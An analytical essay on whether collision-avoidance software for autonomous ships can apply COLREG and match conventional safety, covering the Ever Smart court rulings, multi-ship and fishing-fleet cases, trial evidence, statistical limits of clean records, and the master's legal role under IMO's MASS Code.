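The *Ever Smart* case shows how much judgement a seemingly clear rule can require. On a clear night in February 2015, the container ship was leaving Jebel Ali along a dredged channel just under 0.2 nautical miles wide. The laden tanker *Alexandra I* was waiting for a pilot outside the entrance, moving at 1 to 2.5 knots. For 23 minutes before the collision, neither ship's bearing from the other changed appreciably. The *Ever Smart* was on the tanker's starboard side, so the tanker had to give way if the crossing rules applied.

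The trial judge held in 2017 that the crossing rules did not apply, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The tanker was preparing to enter a narrow channel, where a separate rule requires ships to keep to the starboard side. Its course over the ground had also wandered between 81 and 127 degrees, which the judge did not consider sufficiently defined. Both courts thought good seamanship governed what the tanker should do.

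The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Briggs and Hamblen reasoned that a steady bearing is enough to show that two approaching ships are at risk of collision, even if one of them is on an erratic course. Also requiring a steady course would leave some ships in danger with no rule on which must give way. The tanker's owners argued that good seamanship would be enough in those cases. The judges answered that it is safer for both crews to know which ship must keep clear than for each to improvise without knowing what the other will do.

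In this respect, the decision helps supporters of automation. COLREG has to work for an amateur in a dinghy as well as a tanker's master, so the court preferred a test that anyone with a compass can apply. A program can also measure a bearing, and it needs less judgement when courts prefer firm rules to discretion.

But a program that relied on the closest point of approach might have been slow to recognise the crossing. At two knots, a change of course from 81 to 127 degrees alters the predicted passing distance by roughly 0.3 miles if the ships are a quarter of an hour from meeting. That is as much as the clearance the assessors wanted, so the program's assessment of the danger might have kept changing while the bearing stayed almost constant. Designers can avoid this by making the program track the bearing as well, provided they know that the law gives it special weight.

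The exception for narrow channels is harder to program. According to Briggs and Hamblen, the crossing rules stop applying once an arriving ship is on its final approach and adjusting its course to reach the starboard side of the entrance. A ship that is only waiting to enter must still follow them. They thought the departing ship's crew could tell whether the arriving ship was waiting or on its final approach by watching its course and speed. In 2022, Teare called this explanation novel and preferred a simpler one, in which a ship on its final approach is no longer crossing so as to involve risk of collision.

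A designer who had faithfully encoded the law in 2018 would have had to change the program in 2021. Officers had to learn the new reading too. The Honourable Company of Master Mariners' *Good Seamanship and Navigation Practice* (2021) summarises the case in 1,524 words and counts 67,291 in the four judgments it covers. An owner can update a fleet's software much faster than its officers' habits, but opponents can fairly reply that the update comes only after a court has found the old reading wrong. For a doubtful case, the best design probably looks for a manoeuvre that is lawful on every plausible reading. An early turn away from the entrance would have kept the tanker clear under the crossing rules, and the lower courts' view of good seamanship did not forbid it.

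The case then went back to Teare, who had to decide what "early" meant that night. The assessors thought three minutes would normally be enough to recognise a steady bearing, but allowed five because of the lights on shore and the distance between the ships. The tanker's crew should therefore have recognised the danger 18 minutes before the collision. The assessors thought this was the best time to act, and that 15 minutes before the collision was the latest. The tanker should have turned to starboard to a heading of at least 180 degrees.

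The experienced mariners first considered a range that ended 10 minutes before the collision. After comparing plots of the possible manoeuvres, they decided that this would leave too little distance between the ships. They arrived at precise limits, but they needed time, charts and knowledge of how the encounter ended.

The seven-minute limit and the delays that Müller and colleagues set for their network would let a give-way ship wait until about four and three-quarter minutes before the collision. The tanker's lawyers argued that a turn at almost exactly that time would have been soon enough. Teare rejected this because the ships would have passed within 0.05 to 0.125 miles of each other, which was "manifestly" a close-quarters situation. The experiment was set on the open sea, so this is not a criticism of it, but a network that obeyed the same rules off Jebel Ali could still breach COLREG.

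The assessors at the first trial had advised that the tanker could reasonably approach the channel's first buoys on its own side. Those at the second wanted it to go no closer to the entrance. Teare acknowledged the tension but noted that nobody had asked the first assessors about the crossing rules. A panel of mariners grading an algorithm would also need to know which rules apply, or what looks like a disagreement about seamanship may actually be about the law. The court divided liability 70:30 in the tanker's favour, according to egalegal's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd [2022] EWHC 206*, because a proper look-out on the *Ever Smart* could still have avoided the consequences of the tanker's failure to give way.

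### Three ships, a fishing fleet and a silent opponent

In the earlier crossing example, own ship turns 60 degrees to starboard to avoid a ship on its starboard bow. Suppose a third ship is overtaking own ship at 18 knots, one mile to starboard and half a mile behind. Own ship should keep its course and speed while being overtaken, but the turn would bring it within a quarter of a mile of the overtaking ship in about four minutes.

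The conflict is partly an illusion, because the duty to keep course and speed allows some changes to both. Briggs and Hamblen explain that it allows for whatever the stand-on vessel is visibly doing, including avoiding a third vessel, as long as its purpose is reasonably apparent to the other crew. They quote a judge in a 1928 case: "You keep your speed although you stop to pick up a pilot." A program that treats every change of heading or speed as a breach therefore applies the rule incorrectly.

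Own ship may therefore act, but COLREG does not specify how. If it slows to half speed, the overtaking ship still passes a mile away and the crossing ship 1.9 miles away, close to the Nautical Institute's general figure for the open sea. A planner that compares manoeuvres could find this solution. An officer might notice that the overtaking ship also has the crossing ship to starboard and will pass only about half a mile from it, so it will probably turn to starboard soon and leave room for own ship to do the same. To foresee that turn, software has to apply COLREG from the overtaking ship's position instead of just extending its track.

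That is manageable with three ships. But Porathe warns that in the Singapore Strait or off Skagen in Denmark, avoiding one ship may create a conflict with another, starting an unpredictable cascade. Porathe thinks clever algorithms might cope if they controlled every ship, but sees a clear risk while people control most of them.

Rule 18 requires a power-driven vessel to keep out of the way of a vessel engaged in fishing, which shows special lights or shapes. This duty is clear for each fishing boat, but the rule does not specify whether a ship should pass through a fishing fleet or go around it. Briggs and Hamblen accept that the crossing rules impose no duty before there is a risk of collision, and that until then ships must observe good seamanship. The decision to stay away from a fleet is made at this earlier stage, so it is a matter of good seamanship.

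Suppose 20 boats are fishing within a circle four miles across, centred 12 miles ahead of the ship. If the ship alters course by 18 degrees now and returns to its track afterwards, it passes nearly two miles clear of the circle. The detour adds 1.3 miles, or about five minutes at 15 knots. A program with a seven-minute limit would not react until the ship was about two miles from the nearest boat. It would then have to avoid the boats one after another while they turned with their nets, and predictions based on constant course and speed would often be wrong.

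A designer can solve this with a rule that treats a cluster of boats as one large obstacle. The operational envelope could also exclude fishing grounds, though this would make the ship less useful. The example suggests that software can reproduce an experienced officer's habit once someone has put it into words. The opponents' argument is strongest for habits that nobody has yet described.

In the third hard case, own ship is the stand-on vessel and the other ship does nothing. Reversing the crossing example puts the other ship six miles away on the port bow, heading east, and 17 minutes from collision. When it is three miles away, eight and a half minutes remain. Its crew may not have seen own ship, or they may be planning to turn late.

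Rule 17 makes this decision easier to automate because it first permits the stand-on vessel to act and only later requires it to. Within the permitted period, software needs a defensible policy, such as sounding a warning at one distance and turning at a shorter one, and doesn't have to find a single correct moment to act. COLREG also reduces the risk if both ships act at once. Where circumstances allow, the stand-on vessel must not turn to port for a vessel on its port side, since that turn could take it into the path of the other ship turning to starboard.

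Software can calculate when own ship must act, but the result depends on how quickly the other ship can turn or stop. It can estimate this from the other ship's type and length, though a damaged or heavily loaded ship may respond much more slowly. It is therefore sensible to act well before the estimated limit, as an officer would. Software is also unlikely to lose track of the other ship while dealing with something else.

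### Behaviour that other crews can predict

Other people also have to understand what the algorithm's ship is doing. Porathe argues that software may become dangerous by being too clever. If it tracks every ship over a long range, it may predict a close encounter several hours before a human navigator would and make a turn that seems pointless to a nearby crew. Porathe therefore wants autonomous ships to behave like ships steered by people, even when they could calculate a better manoeuvre.

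Porathe describes a collision in the English Channel to show how the rules can fail because of a misunderstanding. The ferry *St. Germain*, bound from Dunkirk to Dover, turned to port to follow the edge of a traffic separation scheme before crossing it. The pilot of an approaching bulk carrier recognised the ferry and assumed that it would cross ahead as usual. The pilot gave way with a series of small turns to starboard while the ferry kept turning to port, and the ships collided. The pilot's knowledge of the route contributed to the mistake, so experience can also mislead. A program trained on years of ferry tracks might have made the same prediction.

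COLREG already requires some predictability. Under Rule 8, an alteration should be readily apparent to the other vessel, and Teare quotes an earlier judge's advice that a give-way vessel should act "handsomely", so that the other crew has no doubt about what it is doing. A program that recalculates its manoeuvre every few seconds could easily produce the succession of small alterations that ships should avoid under the rule. It needs a minimum turn and a rule that favours its first choice, and designers can specify both. Human-like behaviour is harder to specify, because officers differ and some behave badly.

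Porathe proposes that ships share more information with one another. A ship in autonomous mode could show a purple light, display an "A" beside its symbol on other ships' screens, publish a live chart of the vessels it has detected, and transmit its next waypoints. In a 2014 simulator study of the Humber Estuary, 11 bridge officers, harbour masters, pilots and traffic controllers responded positively overall to seeing other ships' intended routes. Their approval does not show that sharing routes prevents collisions.

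Transmitted routes would remove much of the guesswork between large ships, but they would not help with a yacht or fishing boat that lacks the equipment. The purple light also has a drawback, because a crew that expects the autonomous ship always to give way may take liberties with it. The crew also cannot predict what the ship will do if they are wrong about how it classifies the situation. Porathe admits that a ship could follow COLREG and still surprise people, for example if its sensors set a different limit for restricted visibility than an officer would.

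### Attempts to encode or train seamanship

Researchers who try to code seamanship as rules usually choose the parts of COLREG that can be expressed as geometry. Patil and colleagues, whose work the American Bureau of Shipping supported, cover collision and grounding together, which matters because a lawful turn to starboard is poor seamanship if it runs the ship aground. Stankiewicz and co-authors, cited by Margat and Stadermann, reduce good seamanship to lowering the risk of collision and taking early, appropriate action. Both can be measured, but they leave out most of what the 731 seafarers meant by good seamanship and all of Rule 2(b).

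The *Review* also reports a method that combines fuzzy logic with a graph of risks for encounters among several ships. The *Review* still describes verifying that algorithms interpret and apply COLREG reliably as a major safety challenge.

Designers who need numbers for COLREG's vague terms could take them from recorded traffic. Porathe suggests studying large amounts of AIS data from one area to find how much space navigators keep around their ships and when they normally act. This would probably work well for applying vague standards in familiar waters, but the data record what crews do, which is not always what they should do. An officer of a fast ferry between Sweden and Denmark told Porathe that the ferry kept out of the way of everything that moved, whatever COLREG required. A network trained on that route might learn to manoeuvre when it ought to stand on, and would then confuse crews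 elsewhere. Margat and Stadermann want "good seafarers" to help choose the training data, but someone would still have to decide who counts as one.

Language models offer a different way to learn judgement, because their training includes a great deal of writing about ships, accidents and human behaviour. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) describes a system in which a language model gets navigational data from other tools, turns it into a structured text prompt, and recommends how to avoid a collision. Its developers adapted the model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, so that its advice would follow COLREG. The system only advises the officer, who can still reject bad advice. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) uses models that process both images and text to recognise hazards by their meaning and choose safety manoeuvres.

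Using a model with general knowledge addresses unforeseen cases more directly than the other approaches do. A planner that receives only positions and speeds treats a burning ship as one more moving point. A model with general knowledge could in principle infer, without a written rule for the case, that there may be people in the water and that the ship should keep well clear of them. Models have also improved greatly since early 2025, so the limits of the first maritime systems are a poor guide to what later ones can do. It is still difficult to prove that such a model would depart from a rule only for good reasons.

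A simpler program could check the model's proposals, as with the trained networks discussed earlier. It must not reject every departure from COLREG, because the ship could then never use Rule 2(b). It could allow one only when its own simulation shows that every lawful manoeuvre ends in a collision, which is close to the test of necessity that Briggs and Hamblen describe.

Developers could test the whole system by giving it and a panel of experienced mariners the same encounters, without revealing how they ended, and comparing the manoeuvres and their timing. The panel's answers would vary, as they did for the tanker. The test should work well for checking how the system applies vague standards, and fairly well for checking how it predicts what other crews will do. It would be much less useful for judging departures from the rules, because real examples are rare and the panel would have to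 invent most of them.

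## As safe as a conventional ship: how algorithms and officers compare

Experienced mariners can judge a single manoeuvre, but a flag State has to decide whether the whole ship is safe enough. IMO's MASS Code gives it one measure, the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", which appears in the preamble, the objectives, the approval process and the chapter on risk assessment. None of these passages gives an accident rate, and the Code's definitions do not include "conventional ship".

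"Expected" can mean what conventional ships usually achieve or what the law demands of them. The two differ a good deal. The law requires a rested officer, a look-out at night and a working watch alarm, but some ships have none of these.

### Three readings of the standard

On the most obvious reading, an autonomous ship would be safe enough if ships of its kind had no more accidents than conventional ships over the same distance in the same waters. Showing this would require records of a very large number of voyages. Somebody would also have to decide how to weigh the accidents. A crewless ship can sink without killing anyone on board, so crewless ships might cause fewer deaths overall while colliding more often and putting people on other vessels, such as fishing boats, at greater risk.

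On a second reading, the algorithm must do at least as well as a competent officer in every situation. Testers can gather evidence on whether it does before the ship sails, by putting the software and officers through the same encounters. But this standard is demanding, because a system that prevented a hundred groundings that tired officers would have caused would still fail if it mishandled one unusual encounter that a competent officer would have managed.

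The strictest reading allows no new kinds of failure. Applying it requires an analysis of the design. Taken literally, it would exclude every autonomous ship, because a conventional ship cannot lose a satellite link to its rudder. It would also have excluded radar, which made it possible for officers to cause a collision by misreading a screen.

The most sensible reading of the Code is that the overall risk must be no higher than on a conventional ship, that conduct must be lawful in each encounter, and that the risk assessment must deal with any new kind of failure. The phrase "level of safety" suggests an overall comparison. In the preamble, IMO accepts that autonomy may change the risks and undertakes to manage and reduce them, so the Code does not forbid new kinds of failure as such. But an autonomous ship is also expected to comply with COLREG, and a good average safety record does not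 excuse a breach in a particular encounter. IMO leaves the detailed criteria to the applicant and the Administration, so two flag States could apply the standard quite differently.

Of the new kinds of failure, a software flaw shared by many ships should worry an Administration most. Officers fall asleep individually, but a flaw in software used by 200 ships is present on all of them at once. The Code's chapter on risk assessment covers "random, systematic, and systemic hazards", which is broad enough to include a shared flaw, but an accident rate measured before the flaw has had any effect would not reflect it.

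### How well crews keep the watch

On 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship *NCL Salten* ran aground near Trondheim, Norway, at about 16 knots with 16 crew on board. It stopped seven metres from a cabin on shore. *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the second officer admitted to falling asleep while alone on watch. The officer maintained that no alarm had sounded, and *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reports that inspectors confirmed the bridge watch alarm had been off. It was the ship's third grounding in three years, according to the trade publication The Loadstar.

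Contributors to a mariners' forum thread, *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, wrote that the look-out had gone off watch at 04:20 and that the ship grounded in bright daylight. If so, the officer may have been allowed to act as the sole look-out, but the alarm should have been on. Even the alarm might not have prevented the grounding, because at its longest setting a ship at 16 knots travels more than three miles, a long way in a fjord, before anyone outside the bridge hears it.

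Investigators describe similar accidents on smaller vessels. In New Zealand, a cruise vessel with 57 passengers and nine crew hit the side of Doubtful Sound. *Fatigue led cruise vessel impacting Doubtful Sound mountainside*, by the country's accident investigation commission (TAIC), concludes it is "virtually certain" that the tired master, who was in sole charge, had fallen asleep at the helm. The operator did not monitor how many hours its masters actually rested. In 2014, the *Nora Victoria* grounded off a Norwegian island and sank after its skipper fell asleep. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015) notes that cargo ships of less than 150 gross tonnage did not have to carry a watch alarm, and recommends some equivalent protection for them.

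Larger samples show the same pattern. The *Bridge Watchkeeping Safety Study* (2004) by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that a third of the groundings it reviewed involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night, and that two-thirds of the vessels in collisions were not keeping a proper look-out.

These shares of accidents do not measure how risky a watch is. If officers kept a third of all watches alone, tired and at night, we would expect a third of the groundings to happen on those watches even if they were no riskier than others. To find the extra risk, investigators would need to know how many such watches ended safely, and hardly anybody records that.

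The best argument for software in these cases is that it does not get sleepy. But the cases equally support cheaper remedies, such as a second person on the bridge, an alarm that the crew cannot switch off, or honest records of rest. As with the look-out, a fair comparison therefore includes a properly run bridge as well as that of the *NCL Salten*.

### The 80 percent claim

Supporters of autonomous ships often argue that human error causes about 80% of accidents at sea, so removing people should remove most accidents. The Nippon Foundation (2026), which finances Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, makes this argument. The programme's project director is more cautious in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), writing that human error is "said to" cause approximately 80% of accidents.

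Wróbel (2021) tried to trace where the number came from and, as the title *Searching for the origins of the myth* indicates, regards it as a myth. One trail of citations leads through a 1997 paper to a British research board that gave the figure in 1976. Ships then had larger crews and no satellite positioning, so that share would be a poor guide to today's accidents even if the board had measured it well.

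The result also depends heavily on what one counts. A breakdown on Encyclopedia.pub attributes 67.1% of accident factors to human action, and more than 81% once it includes the human share of equipment failures, other vessels and hazardous materials. In the larger total, a badly maintained pump can count as human error, but such a pump will fail on a crewless ship as well. Removing the bridge team also does not remove the mistakes of designers, programmers and repairers.

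More fundamentally, accident statistics omit the accidents that crews prevent. When an officer notices a failing gyrocompass or turns away from a ship that should have given way, no database records it. *Common misunderstandings about the human element*, from IMarEST, an institute of marine engineers and scientists, makes the related point that removing a person also removes part of the error checking.

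A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents a year, 80 of them caused by errors on the bridge, and its officers prevent another 300 that faults or other ships' mistakes would have caused. Suppose also that software makes none of the errors behind those 80 accidents.

| Share of the 300 that software also prevents | Accidents left from the original 100 | New accidents | Total |
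|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 73% | 20 | 81 | 101 |
| 60% | 20 | 120 | 140 |

Suppose human error on the bridge causes 80% of accidents, and crews prevent another 300 accidents for every 100 that happen. Software that eliminated all of those errors and prevented 90% of the accidents crews now prevent would halve the number of accidents. If it prevented only 60% of them, the number would rise by 40%. Nobody knows how many accidents crews really prevent, so the 80% figure, even if correct, cannot show whether crewless ships would be safer.

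### What ships in service have shown

Japan has the most advanced programme of autonomous ships in commercial service. In its first stage, from January to March 2022, six vessels made demonstration voyages. The second stage put four ships into commercial operation. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) lists their routes and the months they passed the government's inspection.

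| Ship | Type | Route | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger ferry | Shin-Okayama to Shodoshima island | December 2025 |
| *Genbu* | New container ship | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Vehicle and cargo carrier | Kushiro to Hitachi | March 2026 |
| *Mikage* | Container ship | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

The foundation describes the ships as equivalent to Level 4 for cars, which means that they can operate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The ships still carry crews, and the project director describes the idea as an unmanned bridge on a ship with people on board. According to NYK, the system can run the ship without people on board when conditions permit, but its designers did not intend it to do so around the clock. People can step in when traffic is dense, the risk of collision rises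 significantly or the system becomes unstable.

Each ship has to pass two inspections. After the first, people must remain involved in every task of the navigation system. After the second, the crew may operate it without the developers on board. The ferry's two inspections were five months apart. Passing shows that the sensors and the route planner worked as required, but not how often the crew had to take over afterwards, which matters more for a ship meant to sail without a crew.

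The ferry's months in service also can't all be counted as autonomous navigation, because its operator planned to make full use of the functions only once the crew knew the system better, according to Science Japan. The crewing plans are also more modest than the word "unmanned" suggests. NYK gives the example of a coastal cargo ship with six people in three watches of two, where the system would replace one person in each watch. Such a ship would provide evidence about an officer working with software, but little about software alone.

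The best-known voyage of the first stage was the *Suzaku*'s 790-kilometre trip from Tokyo Bay, which took about 40 hours. Riviera's *The incident-free, 790-km autonomous voyage set sail from Tokyo Bay* counts 107 automatic avoidance manoeuvres on the outward leg and reports the programme director's suggestion that the system avoided 400 to 500 ships. The first number is more useful, because the second could easily include ships that would have passed clear anyway. The consortium that built and ran the system also carried out the trial. Calculating a success rate from the 107 manoeuvres would require knowing in how many other encounters the crew took over, and why.

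China's container ship *Zhi Fei* has carried cargo along the coast of Shandong since 2022. It can sail under its crew's control, by remote control or autonomously, so its years in service mix these modes. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* reports that an inland container vessel navigated through the port of Rotterdam in 2026. A successful demonstration shows that the task is possible on a day and a route that the organisers chose.

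Most recent projects aim only to assist the bridge team. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports that test data from real ships suggest a lower risk of collision with AI assistance in challenging navigation. NYK chose a similar arrangement for a car carrier due for completion in March 2026, where the crew supervises the collision-avoidance system and can switch to manual steering at once. Some of the gain may disappear once the officer leaves, as with cameras that support a look-out.

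Reports of the smallest trials describe human help most openly. *Foundation models on the bridge*, the paper mentioned earlier that uses models that process images and text, includes five runs with a real small vessel near a flag that warns of divers. The developers raised each alert by hand. The model then chose a safety manoeuvre, and an operator ashore, who could override it by joystick throughout, took control and brought the vessel to the dock. The paper calls this a qualitative demonstration. It is good evidence that the handover works on real hardware, but the runs did not test whether the system would notice the flag unprompted.

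In all these trials, people helped choose when the software would navigate. That is prudent, but it distorts any comparison of accident rates. Suppose 80% of collisions happen in the most difficult 10% of sailing hours, and crews steer during those hours. The software then sails the other 90%, when conventional ships have only 20% of their collisions. The conventional collision rate in these easier hours is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22% of the overall average. An autonomous ship that matched the overall average would therefore collide four and a half times as often as a crewed ship in the same easy conditions.

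### Algorithms that meet one another

A trial with one autonomous ship also cannot show what happens when many ships navigate themselves with different software. *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023) studied this for the Swedish Transport Administration's shipping research programme, using two collision-avoidance algorithms, one from the equipment maker Wärtsilä and one from the developer SEAMADE. Wärtsilä's algorithm was still in development and meant to advise officers, and the researchers could not see all of its workings.

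The researchers began with two ships and varied the algorithm's settings, including how long before the closest approach it starts to act (18, 12, 6 or 3 minutes) and the safety domain, the area around the ship that others should stay out of. They then simulated busier traffic near Anholt, Fehmarn and Halland, in the waters between Denmark, Germany and Sweden. In some runs every ship had the same algorithm with different settings, and in others ships using two different algorithms met. Human navigators had handled similar situations in an earlier project, so the researchers could compare their tracks with those of the algorithms.

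The earlier crossing example shows how much the first setting matters. The two ships approach each other at about 21 knots, and own ship turns 60 degrees to starboard as soon as the limit is reached.

| Time limit (minutes) | Distance apart at the turn (miles) | Passing distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Only the first two meet the Nautical Institute's general guidance of two miles on the open sea. Mixing settings can be worse than using any one of them on every ship. If the give-way ship acts at six minutes but the stand-on ship's software is set to expect action by twelve, the software may treat the other ship as failing to give way and start its own manoeuvre.

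Weber and colleagues also identify a problem with algorithms that have "no memory". Under COLREG, a ship's duties sometimes depend on how an encounter began. A ship that begins to overtake another must keep clear until it is well past, even if the angle between them later looks like a crossing. Software that classifies the encounter afresh every few seconds may, halfway through, treat the other ship as the one that must give way. Designers who anticipate this problem can fix it by storing the first classification.

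The researchers conclude that different settings lead to different actions and that autonomous ships may be hard to predict in traffic. The human tracks were more orderly, and the researchers want autonomous ships tested against human-operated ones and in mixed traffic. However, more orderly tracks do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, and the study used early versions of two products. Better software will solve some of these problems, such as the missing memory, but it will not by itself solve the mismatch of settings, since two excellent systems can still turn at different times.

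Weber and colleagues propose that all autonomous ships follow a common set of rules and algorithms. Using a single algorithm would end the disagreements, but every ship would then share any flaw in it. Common limits, such as a latest time for the give-way ship to act, would probably achieve most of the benefit with less of that danger. In either case, under the equal-conduct reading of IMO's standard, systems need to be tested with several autonomous ships, because a system that behaves like a good officer among human crews may not do so among ships running the same system or different ones.

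### Why a clean record proves so little

Suppose that the chance of an accident on each voyage is *p* and that voyages are independent. The chance of *n* voyages without an accident is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

After 100 clean voyages, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100. The same rule applies to years of service, and the earlier estimate for the trials with a sole look-out at night was based on it.

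New Atlas cites figures from the insurer Allianz of some 3,000 shipping incidents a year, with around 50 large ships totally lost. Dividing the incidents by the roughly 100,000 ships of 100 gross tonnage or more in the world fleet gives a rough rate of three per 100 ships a year. The table shows how long autonomous ships would have to sail without an accident to show that their accident rate is no higher. The row for collisions assumes that one incident in ten is a collision.

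| Event | Rate per ship-year | Clean ship-years needed | Time with four ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident | 0.03 | 100 | 25 years |
| Collision | 0.003 | 1,000 | 250 years |
| Total loss | 0.0005 | 6,000 | 1,500 years |

If a ship makes 100 voyages a year, the 1,000 ship-years for collisions equal 100,000 voyages. By early December 2026, Japan's four ships had together been in service for a little over three ship-years. Even if the software navigated the whole time and none of the ships had an accident, that record rules out only accident rates above roughly one per ship per year.

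Safe systems can also fail the test. Software as safe as the average crew would have only a 5% chance of completing 1,000 ship-years without a collision, and software ten times as safe would have about a 74% chance. A single collision, even one that was entirely the other ship's fault, raises the requirement to about 1,600 ship-years. If crews keep the difficult hours for themselves, as in the example above, the benchmark falls and the requirement for collisions rises to 4,500 ship-years.

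The formula assumes that voyages are independent and that the system stays the same, and both assumptions are doubtful for software. Voyages are not independent if every ship has the same hidden flaw, so a thousand accident-free years can be followed by a cluster of accidents. An update that changes how the ship avoids others also creates, strictly speaking, a new system with no record. An owner who updates the software twice a year will never accumulate enough years on one version. Administrations can reasonably carry over some confidence from one version to the next, but how much is a matter of engineering judgement and cannot be calculated from the statistics.

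By the same arithmetic, trials alone could not show that any new type of ship is safe, so none of this proves that autonomous ships are dangerous. States regularly approve new designs based on calculations, component tests and experience with similar ships. For the bridge team's work, most of the equivalent evidence has to come from simulation.

### What simulation and formal testing add

A simulator can provide the operating time that trials at sea cannot. A hundred computers, each running at a hundred times real speed, would simulate 1,000 ship-years of traffic in about five weeks. Testers can repeat the run after every update and include fog, fishing fleets and ships that break the rules. They can also put officers through some of the same encounters for comparison.

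They can also use fixed benchmarks. In October 2026, MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) described a test of a commercial navigation system at the Dutch research institute MARIN. The software faced 55 traffic scenarios defined by DNV, including head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more ships. Other tests used dense traffic based on AIS records, fishing vessels and random encounters. The developer did not write the benchmark, which is a clear improvement on most sea trials. But 55 scenarios is a small number. If they were a random sample of encounters, a perfect score would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 5%, although scenarios chosen for their difficulty reveal more than random ones.

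In a presentation, Tamura (2024), of the Japan Ship Technology Research Association, compares assessing collision avoidance to an examination, with question papers and an examination room. The comparison suggests that a fixed benchmark is weak because developers who know the questions can tune their software to them. An Administration should therefore keep some scenarios secret and change them regularly.

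Searching for failures is more efficient than sampling encounters at random. A program like the one Müller and colleagues used to search for counterexamples can find in minutes a failure that would not appear in a million random encounters. Finding no failures is reassuring only as far as the search was thorough. A formal proof covers every case within its assumptions, but proofs so far have assumed one other vessel and perfect measurements.

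All these methods rely on simulation. If the simulated camera detects a fishing boat at two miles and the real one detects it at half a mile, even a million perfect simulated encounters are little evidence that the ship is safe at sea. IMO accordingly recommends simulation before a ship's full-scale test, but says it "should not replace full-scale testing". IMO also expects remote operators to take part in validation in real cases.

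Sea trials are much better at checking a simulator than at measuring an accident rate. One voyage allows hundreds of comparisons between simulation and reality, such as the detection range or how the crews of other ships respond to a turn. Trials can also count close passes. If these are a hundred times as common as collisions, ten ship-years without a close pass would give the same kind of bound on the collision rate as 1,000 ship-years without a collision. Four ships could complete ten ship-years in two and a half years. This works only if close passes lead to collisions as often for software as for people, which testers would have to check.

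The Code already offers a way to collect this evidence. An Administration may issue a provisional certificate that lets a ship begin operating during its tests, for a set period and in a set area, with additional layers of protection. The obvious protection is a crew on the bridge. Each time the crew takes over, the testers could replay the encounter in the simulator without the intervention and see whether the software would have passed clear. They could then count how many takeovers prevented a collision, a figure that has been missing until now, and how many were unnecessary.

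## The master: who commands when the algorithm decides

A ship whose software passes all these tests still needs a master. The master's job combines decision, command and responsibility, which are easy to confuse. A decision is a choice about what the ship does, such as a turn to starboard. Command is the authority to give orders about the ship and to overrule anyone else who works on it. Responsibility is the obligation to answer for the ship's safety.

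Software that replaces the officer of the watch takes over the officer's decisions. A conventional master keeps command and responsibility even while asleep, and the legal dispute is over whether these could also pass to the software, or to someone who has never been aboard the ship.

### What the treaties give the master

Article 94 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires each flag State to assume jurisdiction over a ship's master, officers and crew. Paragraph 4(b) adds that each ship must be in the charge of a master and officers with appropriate qualifications, particularly in seamanship, navigation, communications and marine engineering. STCW defines the master as the person who has command of a ship. Fenton and Chapsos write in *Ships without crews* that the conventions rest on an almost unwritten assumption that the master is a human being on board. The texts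 give some support for the master being human, since STCW refers to a "person" and UNCLOS to qualifications, but neither the STCW definition nor Article 94 states where the master has to be.

SOLAS regulation V/34-1 bars the owner, the charterer, the operating company and anyone else from preventing or restricting a decision that the master's "professional judgement" finds necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment (quoted in shipinspection.eu's *SOLAS regulation V/34. 1 makes it illegal for a person to compromise*). An earlier version, in IMO's *SOLAS Chapter V* (2002), covered decisions necessary for "safe navigation" instead of safety of life.

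The change matters more for an uncrewed ship than for a crewed one. A master who slows a crewed ship in a storm protects the crew, but a master ashore who slows an uncrewed ship far from other vessels may protect only the hull and the cargo. Under the present wording, an owner could argue that slowing the uncrewed ship is a commercial decision and that the regulation does not protect it, unless the ship's fuel or cargo threatens the sea.

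The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which SOLAS makes mandatory, requires the company to state that the master has overriding authority to make decisions about safety and pollution. In the MASS Code, IMO expects companies that run autonomous ships to maintain this principle. But in guidance for seafarers and managers, the International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members insure shipowners against liability, acknowledges that some masters may be reluctant to use this authority for fear of repercussions. Moving masters ashore could make them more reluctant, because a manager who wants the ship to keep its schedule may work in the next room.

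The master has overriding authority so that somebody can refuse the company, and a program that the company configures cannot reliably do that. Software has no career to lose, but the owner can change its settings instead of putting pressure on it. This is a stronger objection to an algorithm as master than any doubt about its navigation, because better navigation does not remove it.

### IMO's answer

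The meaning of "master" on remotely controlled and fully autonomous ships was a high-priority issue in the review of the treaties that IMO's *Autonomous shipping* describes. In the MASS Code, IMO gives a firm answer. There should be a human master responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, with the means to intervene when necessary. The chapter on manning adds four rules:

- The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre.
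- If there are crew or other persons on board, the master should be on board too.
- Several masters may serve in turn on one voyage, but only one may be responsible at any given time.
- A master who takes over command at a remote operations centre should first have enough time to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre.

These provisions are in Part II of the Code, which applies to every autonomous ship. An Administration may waive chapters of Part III, which covers individual functions such as navigation, but nothing in Part II permits this for its own chapters. *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026), by the shipmasters' federation IFSMA, emphasises that the master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore.

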